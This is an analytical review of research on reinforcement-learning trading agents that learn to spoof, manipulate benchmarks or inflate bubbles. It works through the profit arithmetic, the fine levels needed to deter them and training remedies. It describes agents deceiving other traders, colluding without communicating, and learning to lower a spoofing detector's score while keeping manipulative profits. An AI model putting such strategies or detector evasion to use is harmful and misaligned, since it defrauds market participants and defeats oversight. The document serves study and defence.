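$\Pi$ is trading profit. $\psi$ is the number of contracts the trader holds outside the market, and $\beta$ is the price at which they settle. $C$ covers fees and message charges. The next term penalizes inventory $q_t$ at each step, and $\phi$ is the trader's inventory aversion. The last term is the expected fine, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size.

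The rewards used by Mizuta, by Byrd in 2022, and by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas contained only profit, cost and inventory terms. They did not include outside contracts, which can add to a trader's incentive to manipulate, or fines, which can reduce it.

### Contracts that settle on the market price

Many contracts settle against a benchmark, or reference price. A trader who holds such contracts can profit from moving the benchmark even if the trades that move it lose money. Rauterberg and colleagues note that US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates.

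The simulated market follows the design of Wang and colleagues, with one security whose value averages 100,000, but it has only ten ordinary traders, all zero-intelligence, and one manipulator. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades, which here is a simple average because every trade is for one unit. The manipulator holds contracts that either pay it or cost it 40 times the benchmark.

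The manipulator sets its prices like an ordinary trader, then moves each one by a fixed amount in the direction that favours its contracts. It could choose 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers searched for equilibria in three market environments, with prices pushed up and with prices pushed down, and ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined. In all six cases they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500, or 2.5% of the security's average value.

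Its trading profit fell, but its contracts gained more than it lost. A small example with invented figures shows how. Suppose 20 trades determine the benchmark, and the manipulator pays 1,000 too much in four of them:

1. The four purchases cost it an extra 4,000.
2. They raise the average price by 4 × 1,000/20, or 200.
3. Its 40 contracts gain 40 × 200, or 8,000.
4. It ends up 4,000 ahead.

With 40 trades in the benchmark, the same purchases would break even, and with 80 they would lose 2,000. In this simple case, overpaying is profitable whenever the trader holds more contracts than there are trades in the benchmark. In real markets, the contracts that settle on a benchmark often far outnumber the trades used to calculate it.

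The ordinary traders in the simulation also earned more because the manipulator gave them better prices, so they had no reason to avoid or report it. Whoever held the other side of the contracts bore the losses. Total gains from trade also fell, since some units went to traders who valued them less.

Benchmark manipulation works under weaker assumptions than spoofing. Byrd's agent needed other traders to react to the order book, and Mizuta's program needed trend-followers. A benchmark manipulator's own trades count towards the average, so the benchmark moves even if nobody else reacts.

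Manipulation can also be profitable without uneven price impact if the trader holds outside contracts. In the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, no round trip is profitable on its own when impact is linear. With their values for permanent and temporary impact, buying four units and then selling them loses 0.008 on average. But the purchase raises the price by 0.0004, so a trader who also holds 40 contracts that settle at the higher price gains 0.016 on them, twice the loss. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the trade and the loss grows with its square, so if there are no fixed fees, a small enough trade is profitable however few contracts the trader holds.

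In the 2019 study, the researchers supplied the idea of shifting prices, and the manipulator chose only how far to shift them. Shearer and Rauterberg later added strategies generated by deep RL. They again report that the manipulator earns less from trading but significantly more from the benchmark, and more overall. This is stronger evidence of learning because not all the strategies had to follow a rule the researchers wrote.

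This result is weaker evidence than Byrd's that manipulation can come as a surprise, because including $\psi\beta$ in the reward directly rewards the agent for a higher benchmark, whereas Byrd's reward included no term for the other traders' behaviour. The incentive is visible in the formula, but a firm could still create it by accident, for example by training a trading program on the whole company's profit when another department holds the contracts. Leaving the contracts out of the reward would remove the incentive, but the program could then no longer learn to hedge them.

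In the simulation, the people on the other side of the contracts also don't trade in this market, so they cannot push the benchmark back, even though they have the most reason to. If they could, both sides might spend money moving the price in opposite directions, and the manipulator would probably gain less.

### A spoofer that pays by the second

Cartea and colleagues' 2020 model of a deliberate spoofer includes every term in the formula except outside contracts. An investor has 300 seconds to sell 30 shares and can send market orders, post sell orders at the best ask, and post fake bids large enough to make the book buy-heavy. The researchers built in the fake bids, so the investor only decides when to use them. They estimated most of the market's behaviour from Intel's trading in October 2017.

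Trading costs give the investor one reason to spoof. A market order sells at half a cent per share below the mid-price and incurs a fee of 0.3 cents. A sell order that waits at the best ask gets half a cent above the mid-price and a rebate of 0.2 cents. Waiting therefore earns 1.5 cents more per share if a buyer arrives, and fake bids bring buyers sooner. A third of that advantage comes from the exchange's fees and rebates. An exchange that charges for market orders and pays for limit orders makes fake bids more valuable, although it intends only to attract limit orders.

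The charge for spoofing represents the expected fine, and the investor pays it for every second that the fake bids are in the book. The table shows averages from 10,000 simulations. The extra profit is the amount before subtracting the charge.

| Charge per second of spoofing | Extra profit from spoofing | Shares sold by limit order | Shares sold by market order | Shares bought when bait filled |
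|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.13 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| 2.7 cents | $7.07 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 cents | $0 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 |

At 4 cents, the investor trades exactly as it would if it had no fake bids.

Cartea and colleagues give two reasons for the extra profit. The investor trades on better terms, including when its bait fills and it resells the shares, and the price rises while the book is buy-heavy. Multiplying the numbers of orders by the costs and rebates above gives only about $0.27 of the $12.13 for better terms, so nearly all the rest must come from selling at higher prices.

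The result therefore depends on how far fake bids raise the price. In a run with almost no inventory penalty, the price ended an average of 52 cents higher than without spoofing. The estimated rates printed in the paper imply a rise of only about 31 cents, even if the book is buy-heavy for all 300 seconds, so the simulated profits may be too high. The model also assumes that the price doesn't fall back before the investor finishes selling.

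The same rates help explain why spoofing stops at a charge somewhere between 2.7 and 4 cents. In a buy-heavy book, the price rises by about 0.1 cents a second, so 30 unsold shares gain about 3.1 cents a second. Above that charge, spoofing costs more than it earns, apart from the small benefit of faster sales. When few shares are left to sell, even a low charge outweighs the gain, and the investor in the model does stop spoofing then.

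A fixed fine would therefore deter small traders more than large ones. Investors with 9,000 shares to sell would gain about $9.20 a second from the same rise in price, so the charge would have to be 300 times as high to deter them. Cartea and colleagues scale up the charge when they apply their results to larger orders, but a regulator would have to do so deliberately.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

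Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reduce the trader's problem to moving around a small grid. Each cell is a level of portfolio growth in a rising market. Buying one type of contract moves the trader up, buying another type moves it right, and selling moves it back. The goal is the top right cell. A blocked cell means too few people are willing to trade.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
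| **Top** | Trader | Blocked | Goal |
| **Bottom** | Open | Open | Open |

An honest trader starting at the top left needs four steps to reach the goal, moving down, right, right and up. A spoofer can place a large fake order that moves the blockage to the bottom row, and then reach the goal in two steps. Four of the trader's nine actions are labelled manipulative. In the basic version, a successful move costs 1 whether it is honest or manipulative, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%.

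The researchers then raised the cost of every manipulative action. At 4.53, only honest actions were optimal. That figure is easier to interpret if we work it out by hand. Suppose the trader receives 1 in every step after reaching the goal, so that arriving there is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. With a cost of $c$ for the manipulative step, the two routes are worth

$$\text{honest:}\quad -(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) + 0.95^4 \times 20 = 12.58,$$

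$$\text{spoofing:}\quad -c - 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times 20 = 17.10 - c.$$

Spoofing stops being worthwhile when $c$ passes 4.52, almost exactly the published figure of 4.53. That figure is therefore the value of reaching the goal two steps sooner. It does not convert to dollars, and it would change with a longer detour or a more patient trader.

In the version with pinging, the trader is unsure where the hidden orders are. It stopped pinging when the cost of doing so reached 4.91. The researchers describe this as a higher transaction cost rather than a fine, because pinging is not considered illegal.

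They also tried making manipulation less reliable. Some spoofing and pinging actions remained optimal even when manipulation moved the blockage only 10% of the time, and they concluded that fines work better than making manipulation unreliable. This overstates how robust spoofing is. By the calculation above, a trader at the top left who keeps trying to move the blockage can expect at most 14.6 when spoofing works half the time, compared with 12.58 for the honest route. At 10% it can expect only about 10.5, so it should take the honest route, as it does in the published solution. The break-even success rate is about 19%.

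Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining spoofing actions at 10% lead in the same direction as honest ones. They also cost the same. Where the two are equally good, a trader has no reason to prefer honesty, but even a tiny extra cost for spoofing would give it one. Combining unreliable manipulation with a small fine might therefore work well, but the study didn't test this.

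The choice of grid also matters. The researchers say they chose one where manipulation could be optimal, and that it might not be in more complex grids. They also calculated the best policy directly, so it accounts for the fine without the trader having to pay it. An agent learning by trial and error would have to pay the fine before it could learn to account for it.

### A break-even fine

Outside these models, a spoofer may never be caught. If spoofing brings in an extra profit $G$, and regulators impose a fine $F$ with probability $p$, a trader who cares only about average profit gains from spoofing when

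$$G > pF.$$

Suppose a program makes an extra $50 each time it spoofs, and it spoofs 1,000 times a day. Over 250 trading days, it makes an extra $12.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that a year of this leads to a fine, the fine would have to be $125 million to cancel the expected gain.

The trading firm Tower Research Capital agreed in 2019 to pay about $60 million over spoofing allegations, according to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020). A 10% chance of a fine that size would cost the firm in the example an average of $6 million a year, so spoofing would still be profitable. The chance would have to be above 21% for spoofing to lose money.

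Fines can be much larger. In September 2020, US regulators fined JPMorgan Chase $920 million for eight years of manipulation in markets for precious metals and Treasury securities, a case that Williams and Skrzypacz use to introduce their model. Spread over those eight years, the fine comes to $115 million a year, or $460,000 per trading day. A bank that was certain of such a fine would lose money on any manipulation that earned less than $460,000 a day. If it expected to be caught one time in five, the break-even point would fall to $92,000 a day.

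The result also depends on whether the fine grows with the amount of spoofing. US law allows a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for each count of spoofing. If regulators treated every sequence in the example as a separate count and always imposed the maximum fine, they would need to punish only one sequence in 20,000 to cancel the $50 gain. But with a single fine for the whole year, the thousandth sequence of the day adds little to the expected penalty unless it makes detection more likely.

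These calculations leave out prison, legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation, all of which may deter people more than the fine does.

### Why a real fine may teach the agent nothing

A Q-learning agent changes its estimates only after receiving rewards, so a fine has to be part of its training to affect what it learns. A compliance officer, by contrast, can read about JPMorgan's fine and tell a trading desk to stop spoofing.

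An agent is unlikely to be fined by chance during training. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days. If regulators had a 10% chance of fining a firm over a 250-day year, and imposed any fine immediately, more than 99% of ten-day training runs would contain no fine. In those runs, the agent would learn the same policy as if spoofing were legal.

Delay between the manipulation and the fine makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent acts once a second and multiplies future rewards by 0.9999 for each second of delay. A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, so when the agent decides whether to spoof, a $1 billion fine that arrives ten trading days later counts as a loss of about seven cents, and one that arrives after eight years counts as practically nothing.

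A designer could make the agent give more weight to later rewards and penalties, but it would still have to learn which of its actions caused the fine. None of the seven facts available to Byrd's agent shows whether it spoofed last year. When the fine arrived, the learning rule would first lower the estimated value of the agent's most recent action, which might be an ordinary sale or doing nothing.

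Even immediate fines are hard to learn from if they are rare. Suppose each spoof earns $50 and has a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100, so spoofing loses an average of $50. Now suppose that the agent uses Byrd's minimum learning rate of 0.1, and ignore any later rewards:

1. Before the first fine, the agent's estimate for spoofing is close to $50.
2. The first fine lowers the estimate by about $100,000.
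3. Each later attempt without a fine closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and $50.
4. After 73 such attempts, the estimate is positive again.

On average, there are 10,000 attempts between fines. If the agent kept trying, its table would show spoofing as profitable for more than 99% of that time, even though spoofing loses money on average. But after a fine, the agent would spoof only occasionally, when exploring, so it might otherwise avoid spoofing for a long time. If exploration had ended, it might never spoof again. Two identical agents could therefore end up with opposite policies because one was fined early. A smaller learning rate would make the estimate more accurate in the long run, but the agent would need millions of attempts to measure the expected fine to within a few dollars.

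Cartea and colleagues solve this in their model by charging the average cost immediately. In the example, a designer would subtract $100 from the reward every time the agent spoofed. If the agent cares only about average profit, the best policy would be the same as with the rare fine, but the agent could learn it after a few attempts. The designer could also set the charge to reflect penalties that other firms have paid, so the agent would not need to repeat their mistakes.

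To penalize spoofing, the designer needs a way to recognize it. Cartea and colleagues can charge for each second of spoofing because their investor has a separate action for it, and Martínez-Miranda and colleagues can raise the cost of actions already labelled manipulative. An agent like Byrd's has only ordinary actions. A charge on each cancellation would penalize its bait orders, but also honest traders who cancel when prices move. A more selective charge requires a program that scores whole sequences of orders, such as Byrd's spoofing detector, but the agent may then learn to get a low score while keeping the profit.

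## Several learning traders in one market

In nearly all the experiments so far, one program learned while every other trader followed fixed rules. Q-learning's guarantee of reaching the best policy assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of success. If a second program is also learning, those chances shift whenever it changes its policy, so neither program is certain to find its best policy or even to settle on one. Two manipulators might interfere with each other or profit from each other's deceptive orders, and if their victims learn too, those orders might stop working.

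### Riding another market maker's bait

Cartea and colleagues added a second market maker to the model they had tested on Nasdaq data. Each market maker observes its own inventory and whether the book is tilted, but not the other's inventory. If only one posts a large order, or both post large orders on the same side, the book tilts toward that side. Large orders on opposite sides offset each other, and the book changes as it normally would.

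The Apple figures from the single-trader model show how one market maker can benefit from the other's bait. Suppose both hold two units, the book is sell-heavy, and they act once a second:

1. The first market maker posts a large buy order as bait, with a 22.0% chance of buying a unit it doesn't need. The second posts a small sell order, which has a 10.5% chance of filling.
2. Other traders add bids, so the book is buy-heavy when the market makers next act.
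3. Both post sell orders, and each order now has a 19.1% chance of filling.

The second market maker sells an average of 0.30 units over the two seconds, compared with 0.24 if it had posted the same small orders with no one else baiting. It also avoids the risk of buying more stock. The two market makers don't need to communicate, because both respond to the same public signal.

The model exaggerates this benefit because it ignores competition between the market makers' orders. On a real exchange, two sell orders at the best ask would wait in the same queue, and the later one would fill less often.

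### Do they coordinate or clash?

The experiment had two market makers, a cautious one ($\alpha = 10^{-4}$) and one that tolerated more inventory ($\alpha = 10^{-5}$). Cartea and colleagues first trained each separately to find its best policy for a market without the other. They then used Q-learning to train the two together, starting from the separately calculated values, until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps.

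The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 half-second steps, with the cautious market maker's figure first. In the published results, the columns for each market maker trading alone appear to be misplaced, and the table corrects them.

| Stock and starting inventories | Each alone | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, both 0 | 27.0 / 32.4 | 30.7 / 32.8 | 21.3 / 32.1 |
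| Amazon, both 4 | 14.5 / 17.4 | 16.2 / 18.3 | 1.2 / 15.2 |
| Amazon, 4 and −4 | 14.5 / 14.5 | 22.1 / 18.3 | 1.1 / 14.4 |
| Cisco, both 0 | 37.3 / 40.3 | 40.9 / 41.0 | 32.6 / 39.8 |
| Cisco, both 4 | 9.5 / 7.7 | 9.4 / 8.7 | 0 / 14.9 |
| Cisco, 4 and −4 | 9.6 / 7.9 | 21.1 / 19.7 | 0 / 14.5 |

Cartea and colleagues conclude that separately trained market makers coordinate when they start with no stock or with opposite positions, and clash when both start with four units, but the clash seems to come from the misplaced columns. As printed, the tolerant market maker's count for Amazon falls from 32.4 alone to 18.3 with a rival, but 32.4 appears to be its count when it starts with no stock. With the columns corrected, it spoofs slightly more with a rival than alone, for both stocks and all three step lengths. Large orders on opposite sides were also rare, making up less than 5% of large orders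 in every case reported for these two stocks.

The evidence for coordination is also weaker than it looks. Spoofing increases most for Cisco when the two market makers hold opposite positions, with each spoofing more than twice as often as it would alone. In about 41 of the 50 steps, exactly one of them posted a large order, which suggests that they took turns tilting the book in opposite directions. Cisco's book usually stays buy-heavy for several steps, so a lone market maker with stock can bait once and then try to sell several times. If a rival keeps tilting the book back, the market maker with stock has to bait again each time. More spoofing could therefore mean that the two are undoing each other's work. Their profits would help show whether they are coordinating, but the study reports only how often they spoofed.

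Cartea and colleagues find that two learning market makers trained together coordinate their manipulation in one of two ways. If they start with no inventory, each takes advantage of the other's manipulative order sequences, and spoofing increases. Otherwise, the more cautious market maker takes advantage of the more risk-tolerant one's sequences. García Arenas repeats the conclusion that learning market makers can coordinate their manipulation.

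The restored columns don't support the first pattern, because the tolerant market maker spoofs about as often as it would alone and the cautious one spoofs less. They fit the second pattern better. With Cisco at half-second steps, the cautious market maker stops spoofing when it starts with four units, while the tolerant one spoofs nearly twice as often as it would alone.

Noise in Q-learning's estimates, rather than the rival, could have made the cautious market maker abandon a strategy that was only slightly profitable. The pair used Q-learning, while the lone market makers used calculated policies. Training one market maker by Q-learning with no rival would show whether noise alone was enough, but Cartea and colleagues report no such test.

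Firms also have good reason not to train this way in a live market. With the study's settings, an algorithm would act at random more than half the time for its first 69,000 steps, which is about three trading days at one step a second. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge the cost and expect firms to do most or all of their training offline.

If free-riding occurs, it would complicate surveillance. A market maker that only waits for other traders' spoof orders places none of its own, so a detector that examines each trader's orders separately would have no basis for flagging it, even though it profits from the spoofing.

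### Speculators who inflate a trend together

Several learners can also manipulate prices by trading, without fake orders. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, published by Knowledge at Wharton in October 2026, covers research on AI speculators that manipulate investors who chase trends. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the underlying study, in which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a market with three main groups. A few speculators have information about what an asset is worth. Positive-feedback investors buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints limit how much of it they can correct.

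The manipulation starts with real news. When good news raises the asset's value, the speculators buy aggressively together, and the trend-chasers follow, pushing the price above the new value. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to that value. Goldstein says the speculators profit from both the exaggerated rise and the fall. They can do the same in reverse after bad news.

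The speculators here trade more aggressively, and their profit depends on other investors misreading the price. This differs from price-fixing, as in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, where speculators earn more by trading less aggressively against one another and don't need to mislead anyone.

Dou identifies two reasons such a scheme is hard to sustain. One is that each speculator wants to sell first. Suppose two of them have pushed an asset worth 100 up to 120 (all figures are invented). If they sell gradually together, each receives an average of 112. If one sells everything early, it receives 117 and leaves the other with 106. Each therefore has a reason to break the plan when the bubble is largest.

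The other problem is that punishment is weak. A speculator that breaks the plan early may prevent a large bubble from forming, and the others then have little profit to deny that speculator.

In the simulations, the algorithms overcame these problems without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Under a simple price-trigger rule, a trader cooperates until the price crosses a threshold that suggests someone has broken the plan, then trades aggressively. Goldstein says that sustaining a bubble takes something more complex, but the principle is similar, in that each speculator infers from the price whether the others are still cooperating.

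### What planning adds to trial and error

Goldstein contrasts two kinds of Q-learning. A "reactive" learner updates its estimates only from outcomes it has already experienced. A "coupled" learner, which Goldstein also calls AI planning, has additional structure that helps it anticipate how events will develop. It can foresee that buying now will raise the price, that the rise will attract trend-chasers, and that their buying will create a better opportunity to sell. In Goldstein's illustration, only the coupled learners produce the bubble.

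Manipulation doesn't always require planning, since Byrd's agent and Mizuta's evolved program both manipulated the market without it. But each was the only learner in its market.

With several learners, an early purchase is profitable only if the others also buy and then hold, which they rarely do while they are still experimenting. Two speculators choosing randomly between buying and selling would both buy for five steps and then both sell for five only about once in a million attempts. Q-learning can learn such a sequence one step at a time, but each step looks worthwhile only if the other speculator is already doing its part. Planning probably helps by letting a learner recognize the value of an early purchase before it has experienced many complete bubbles.

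The simulations tracked the speculators' trades and compared the price with the asset's underlying value. Goldstein concludes that planning makes prices more volatile and markets more fragile. In conference slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the fall "crash-like". Goldstein describes a typical path but doesn't report how large the bubbles were, how much the trend-chasers lost, or how many training runs ended in manipulation. The work is therefore evidence that learners can coordinate a bubble, but it doesn't show that they usually will.

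The result also depends on the trend-chasers. According to Dou, the algorithms settle on destabilizing strategies when feedback trading is strong. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents transfer well to real markets because an algorithm doesn't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That may be true of the speculators, but the researchers specified how the trend-chasers behave, and real investors might stop chasing prices after enough losses.

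### Would learning victims stop reacting?

No published simulation appears to let both a manipulator and its victims learn by trial and error. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, both market makers can learn, but the traders who respond to their bait cannot. In Dou's model, the speculators learn, but the trend-chasers follow a rule. Wang and colleagues came closest to modelling victims that learn, by letting ordinary traders choose new strategies after a spoofer arrived, but that spoofer always posted the same kind of bait.

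A simple calculation suggests what learning victims would do. Suppose a trader buys whenever the book is buy-heavy, gaining one tick if the imbalance is genuine and losing two if it is fake. If a share $f$ of these imbalances is fake, the average gain is

$$(1 - f) \times 1 - f \times 2 = 1 - 3f.$$

Reacting to order-book imbalances remains profitable as long as fewer than one in three are fake. If one in five is fake, a trader who has learned this perfectly will still react, and the spoofer will profit. Above one in three, traders should stop reacting, which should make spoofing unprofitable. A learning spoofer would then post fewer fake orders, imbalances would become more reliable, and traders would have reason to trust them again.

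Learning by victims would therefore probably limit spoofing without eliminating it, much as changes of strategy did in the simulations of Wang and colleagues.

Several spoofers could reach the limit much sooner than one. If a single spoofer produces 5 of every 100 buy-heavy books, the signal is still worth following. If nine more spoofers each produce as many, there are 50 fake imbalances for every 95 genuine ones, so just over a third are fake. Each spoofer keeps the profit from its own fake orders but bears only part of the loss when the signal becomes less reliable, so each has little reason to hold back. The experiments with two market makers can't show this effect because the other traders don't learn.

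Victims might also learn more slowly than manipulators. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. This would make it hard for a human trader to recognize a scheme. But a trader doesn't need to understand an algorithm to stop losing money to it. A firm that trades on volume imbalance, for example, can measure whether the signal is still profitable and give it less weight if it isn't.

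Individual investors who chase trends may adapt less, since many don't measure their results as carefully and newcomers can replace those who give up. If so, learning by victims would weaken pump-and-dump schemes less than it would weaken spoofing, though no experiment has compared the two.

Research on how people respond to AI traders has begun, but it doesn't yet cover manipulation. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models humans who anticipate how AI traders behave and respond strategically. To isolate how well the algorithms trade, it removes the AI traders' market power, so they can't profit by moving the price. A test of manipulation would have to restore that power and let both sides learn. It would also need to vary how quickly each side learns, because a manipulator that adapts in minutes could keep finding new ways to deceive traders who review their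 strategies once a month.

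## Training a trading agent not to spoof

Other traders may learn to ignore fake orders, but a firm can also try to keep its own agent from posting them. Byrd tried this in the same simulated market where the unrestricted agent had learned to spoof. Byrd used the spoofing detector, which gives an agent's last 20 messages to the exchange a score from 0 to 1. In one experiment the score was used to reduce the agent's reward, and in another to change how the agent chose its actions.

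### Reward shaping

When the agent sells its stock at a profit of $r$, it receives a smaller reward $r'$:

$$r' = r\,[1 - \Theta]$$

Here $\Theta$ is the detector's score for the last 20 messages. If the agent posts bait orders, then sells for a profit of 500 dollars and gets a score of 0.9, its reward is 50 dollars. An honest sale that makes 80 dollars and scores 0 earns the full 80, so the agent learns to favour honest sales.

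Byrd's formula reduces only profits. If it also reduced losses, a failed spoof that cost 500 dollars would count as a loss of 50, and the agent would have less reason to avoid spoofing.

This formula leaves the agent some of the profit from spoofing unless the score is exactly 1, whereas a large enough fine would turn spoofing into a loss. At a score of 0.9, spoofing still pays better than honest trading if it earns more than ten times as much before the reduction. With 2,500-share bids, the unrestricted agent earned about 120 times as much as Byrd's hand-written honest policy. The score at the moment of sale would have to be above 0.99 to remove an advantage that large.

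### Action reranking

The second method leaves the reward alone. Before each choice, the program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history and has the detector score the result. Before Boltzmann exploration turns the agent's estimated values into probabilities, Byrd multiplies each value by one minus the score:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,Q(s,a)\,[1 - \Theta_a]}}{\sum_j e^{\,Q(s,j)\,[1 - \Theta_j]}}$$

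$\Theta_a$ is the score the agent's history would have if the agent took action $a$. The table shows an example with three actions and invented values.

| Action | Estimated value | Chance without reranking | Detector score | Adjusted value | Chance with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bid | 3 | 67% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Sell | 2 | 24% | 0 | 2 | 64% |
| Do nothing | 1 | 9% | 0 | 1 | 24% |

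The formula has two weaknesses. A score of 1 reduces the bid's value only to 0, so the agent would still place it 9% of the time. And if the agent expects a suspicious action to lose money, the adjustment makes that action more likely. For example, a score of 0.9 changes a value of −2 to −0.2. Multiplying each action's probability by one minus its score, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, would avoid both problems.

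Byrd adapted reranking from work on text-based games by Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021). In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, they trained agents in small worlds where behaving badly could be quicker. A superhero, for example, could get information by beating an informant or doing them a favour. The researchers judged each action with a classifier trained on a children's comic strip about good and bad conduct, and found that reranking balanced the task and the norms better than adding a second reward for good conduct. A sum of two rewards is hard to tune, and the agent may pursue one and neglect the other.

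With reranking, the agent still learns its values from the full profit, so bait may keep a high value in its table. If someone switched off the detector, the agent could go back to spoofing. Reward shaping lowers the value in the table itself, though the agent would need the detector again if it kept learning.

### What the corrected agents earned

Byrd trained and tested the corrected agents the same way as the earlier ones. The table shows average daily results in dollars. The unrestricted agent's profits and losses are for 2,500-share bids, while its score is an average over all bid sizes. The OBI traders are the ten that trade on order-book imbalance.

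| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Each slower OBI trader | All ten OBI traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | −12,900 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | −13,900 |
| Unrestricted agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −7,024,000 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −786,000 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −768,000 |

Both methods reduced the detector score by more than 90%. The corrected agents earned about a third as much as the unrestricted agent, but roughly 40 to 50 times as much as the honest agents. They also avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that the corrected agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof.

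### Are the corrected agents honest?

The OBI traders' losses cast doubt on that conclusion. The slower ones each lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day when trading alongside a corrected agent, around 50 times as much as alongside an honest one. The fastest made about $2,000 a day alongside an honest agent and lost $11,000 to $12,000 alongside a corrected one. The remedies made the agent less harmful, cutting the OBI traders' total losses by 89%, more than they cut the agent's profit, but something about its orders was still costing these traders a lot of money.

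The agent may still have spoofed occasionally. If the guidance had failed completely in one training run out of ten and worked perfectly in the other nine, the average score would be about 0.076 and each slower OBI trader would lose about $77,000 a day, both close to the results for reward shaping. But the agent's average profit would be only about $6,600, so occasional spoofing probably isn't the whole explanation.

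The agent may also have found a profitable way to use large bids that the detector doesn't recognize. The detector scores the sequence in which an agent buys, sells and cancels, but ignores the volume in the book, which the OBI traders react to. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour it recognizes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls behaviour that follows the letter of a norm but not its spirit "norm avoidance", and warns that agents trained under formally defined norms are prone to it.

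A more innocent explanation is that any large waiting bid misleads the OBI traders, even one that the agent wants to fill. Neither honest agent in the table posts waiting bids, so the results don't measure how much damage honest bids would do. Byrd could have tested this with a hand-written policy that posts bids of the same size and leaves them until they fill.

The low scores can't settle the question, because the same detector guided the agents and graded them. Byrd had trained six types of neural network to detect spoofing, and could have used one to guide the agents and another to grade them. Even that test would have been limited, since all six learned from the same hand-coded spoofer and might have missed the same kinds of spoofing. Manipulators can also learn to avoid detection, as Nandi, Bose and colleagues found in *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulator for testing controls on trading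 programs.

A detector can also penalize honest behaviour. In the simulations of Nandi and colleagues, a learned detector raised false alerts in 15 of 100 sessions for a large, legitimate market maker that often replaced its quotes. If a firm used such a detector for reward shaping, its market maker would lose reward for legitimately replacing its quotes. Byrd's market had no market makers, so the experiment couldn't reveal this problem.

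Byrd recommends guiding agents with several detectors at once, and suggests that regulators could require it. *The Agentic Regulator* extends the proposal beyond individual agents. A firm would combine the orders of all its agents to look for spoofing spread across them, and regulators would watch for spoofing's effects on volatility and price discovery as well as for suspicious patterns. Monitoring effects seems especially useful because the OBI traders' losses revealed a problem that the detector scores did not. Finding out whether spoofing had caused those effects would still take an investigation.

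### Removing risky actions

A firm could instead take away the actions that spoofing requires. Byrd's restricted agent could only buy or sell immediately, or do nothing, so it could not post bait orders or cancel them. On its few losing days, it lost only $195 on average. This safeguard needs no spoofing detector, so the agent has no detector score it could learn to lower.

It doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation, though. Mizuta's program also had only those three actions, and it discovered a pump-and-dump.

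Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2025), in *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market*, restricted their agent in the opposite way. They first used neural networks to calculate a policy for a market maker that could send market orders, limit orders and cancellations. In one version of their simulated market, where each market order made others more likely for a while, the policy bought aggressively at the start and then sold slowly. Its average profit was close to zero, but they call it a "pump and dump" and describe it as obviously illegal. They suggest that the policy was exploiting a known flaw in that type of simulation that lets such round trips make a profit.

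For their later RL agent, they removed market orders, mainly to simplify learning, and kept limit orders and cancellations at the best prices. The agent can no longer pump the price with market orders, but it still has the two abilities that Byrd had removed to prevent spoofing.

Few market makers could work under Byrd's restriction, because they earn the spread through waiting orders and need to cancel them when prices move. Limiting order size might be more practical. In the market-maker model of Cartea and colleagues, where a large order trades no more than a small one, removing large orders would prevent spoofing, and the market maker would lose only what it gained by unbalancing the order book.

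On a real exchange, large orders can fill completely, so a size limit has a cost. Nandi and colleagues measured it in their simulator with a gate, a check that rejects an order before it reaches the market. The gate capped a trader's waiting volume on each side of the book at a multiple of the usual volume at the best price:

- **Twice the usual volume:** The cap had almost no effect on a small market maker or on two programs that were gradually filling large orders. A large market maker traded slightly more than before. It lost 9% of its volume when the researchers also blocked new orders from traders that cancelled too often.
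- **The usual volume:** The cap shut the large market maker out almost entirely, and one of the programs filled 20 percentage points less of its order.

The looser cap would not stop a trader from tilting the book. If each side holds 1,000 shares, a trader could add 2,000 to the bids and raise the volume imbalance to 0.5, above the buy-heavy threshold of 1/3. The stricter cap would limit the imbalance to 1/3. In this simple case, a cap strict enough to prevent a tilt would also drive out large market makers.

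Gates can also make surveillance results look better than they are. Nandi and colleagues prove that if a gate caps waiting volume at twice the usual amount, a detector that reacts only at three times the usual amount can never raise an alert. The gate would then guarantee zero alerts, so their absence wouldn't show whether the agent had learned not to spoof.

### Training agents to follow rules

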